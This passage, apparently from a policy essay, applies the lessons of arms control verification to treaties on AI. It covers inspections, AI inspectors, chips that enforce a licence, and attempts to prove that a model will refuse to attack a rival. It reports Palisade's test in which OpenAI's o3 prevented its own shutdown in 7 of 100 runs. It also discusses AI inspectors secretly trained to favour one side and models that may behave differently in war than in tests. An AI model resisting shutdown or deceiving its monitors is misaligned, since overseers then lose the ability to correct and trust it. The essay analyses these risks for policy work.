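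But the convention had no inspections, so it is weak evidence about agreements that have them. The INF Treaty had inspections, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Its inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. This suggests that inspections affect whether an autocracy complies, although Gorbachev and Putin also wanted very different things.

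Germ weapons are also easier to hide than leading AI projects, at least for now. A small laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria with the same equipment used to make vaccines, while training the most powerful models takes large buildings full of scarce chips. That difference would shrink if developers learned to train such models with far less computing power.

Democracies can violate arms control agreements or come close to it. In 2001 American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have produced germs. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The work became public partly because the United States has a free press.

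Because the United States is more open than China, reporters, courts and departing employees might expose a secret American project even without foreign inspectors. China would need to admit more inspectors for its assurances to be equally believable. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that closed states will find inspections especially dangerous, because inspectors could learn more that was not already public. Inspections would be safer for Beijing at data centres run by civilian companies than at military bases or security service offices. China could more easily accept a treaty that covered only civilian data centres, but Washington would then worry about the military ones.

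### Whether AI could make commitments checkable

Human inspectors remember what they see, but Harack points out that a computer program can examine secret data, report whether the data breaks a rule and keep nothing else. Both governments can read every line of the program beforehand. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, it would answer one narrow question.

A simple program can count operations or compare records, but it can't determine whether a new model could help disable a nuclear command system. An AI inspector might be able to, because it could run thousands of tests and adapt them to what it found. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do such testing with less risk to confidentiality than human inspectors.

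Nobody can read a large AI model line by line, so each government would worry that the other had secretly trained the AI inspector to favour it. They could each supply an inspector and run both inside the neutral data centre, but a hostile government could then make its own inspector report false violations. A verdict of "guilty" alone would also convince few other countries. The accuser would need to show evidence, which might contain the secrets that the system was meant to protect.

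AI chips could enforce an agreement as well as check it. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that refuse to do forbidden work or that slow down unless their licence is regularly renewed. If these worked, an attempt to race in secret would fail at once, which would solve the problem of late detection. But whoever controlled the licences could threaten to shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this danger, though each state would still depend on chips that another state might have learned to control.

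A more ambitious idea is for a state to prove that it has trained its most powerful AI to refuse to attack or subvert the other side. Monitors could check the training data and test the model, but a model that passed might still behave differently in a war. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests from May 2025 in which the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and it still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but a rival would need a far lower failure rate before trusting one with its survival.

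The state could also retrain the model later, so its rival would have to keep checking for as long as the promise mattered. A government that expels inspectors before anyone has won the race gives its rival a reason to resume racing, but one that has already gained a decisive advantage could expel them without fearing the response. Verification can therefore support an agreement not to seek such an advantage, but it can't by itself make the winner keep a promise not to use one.
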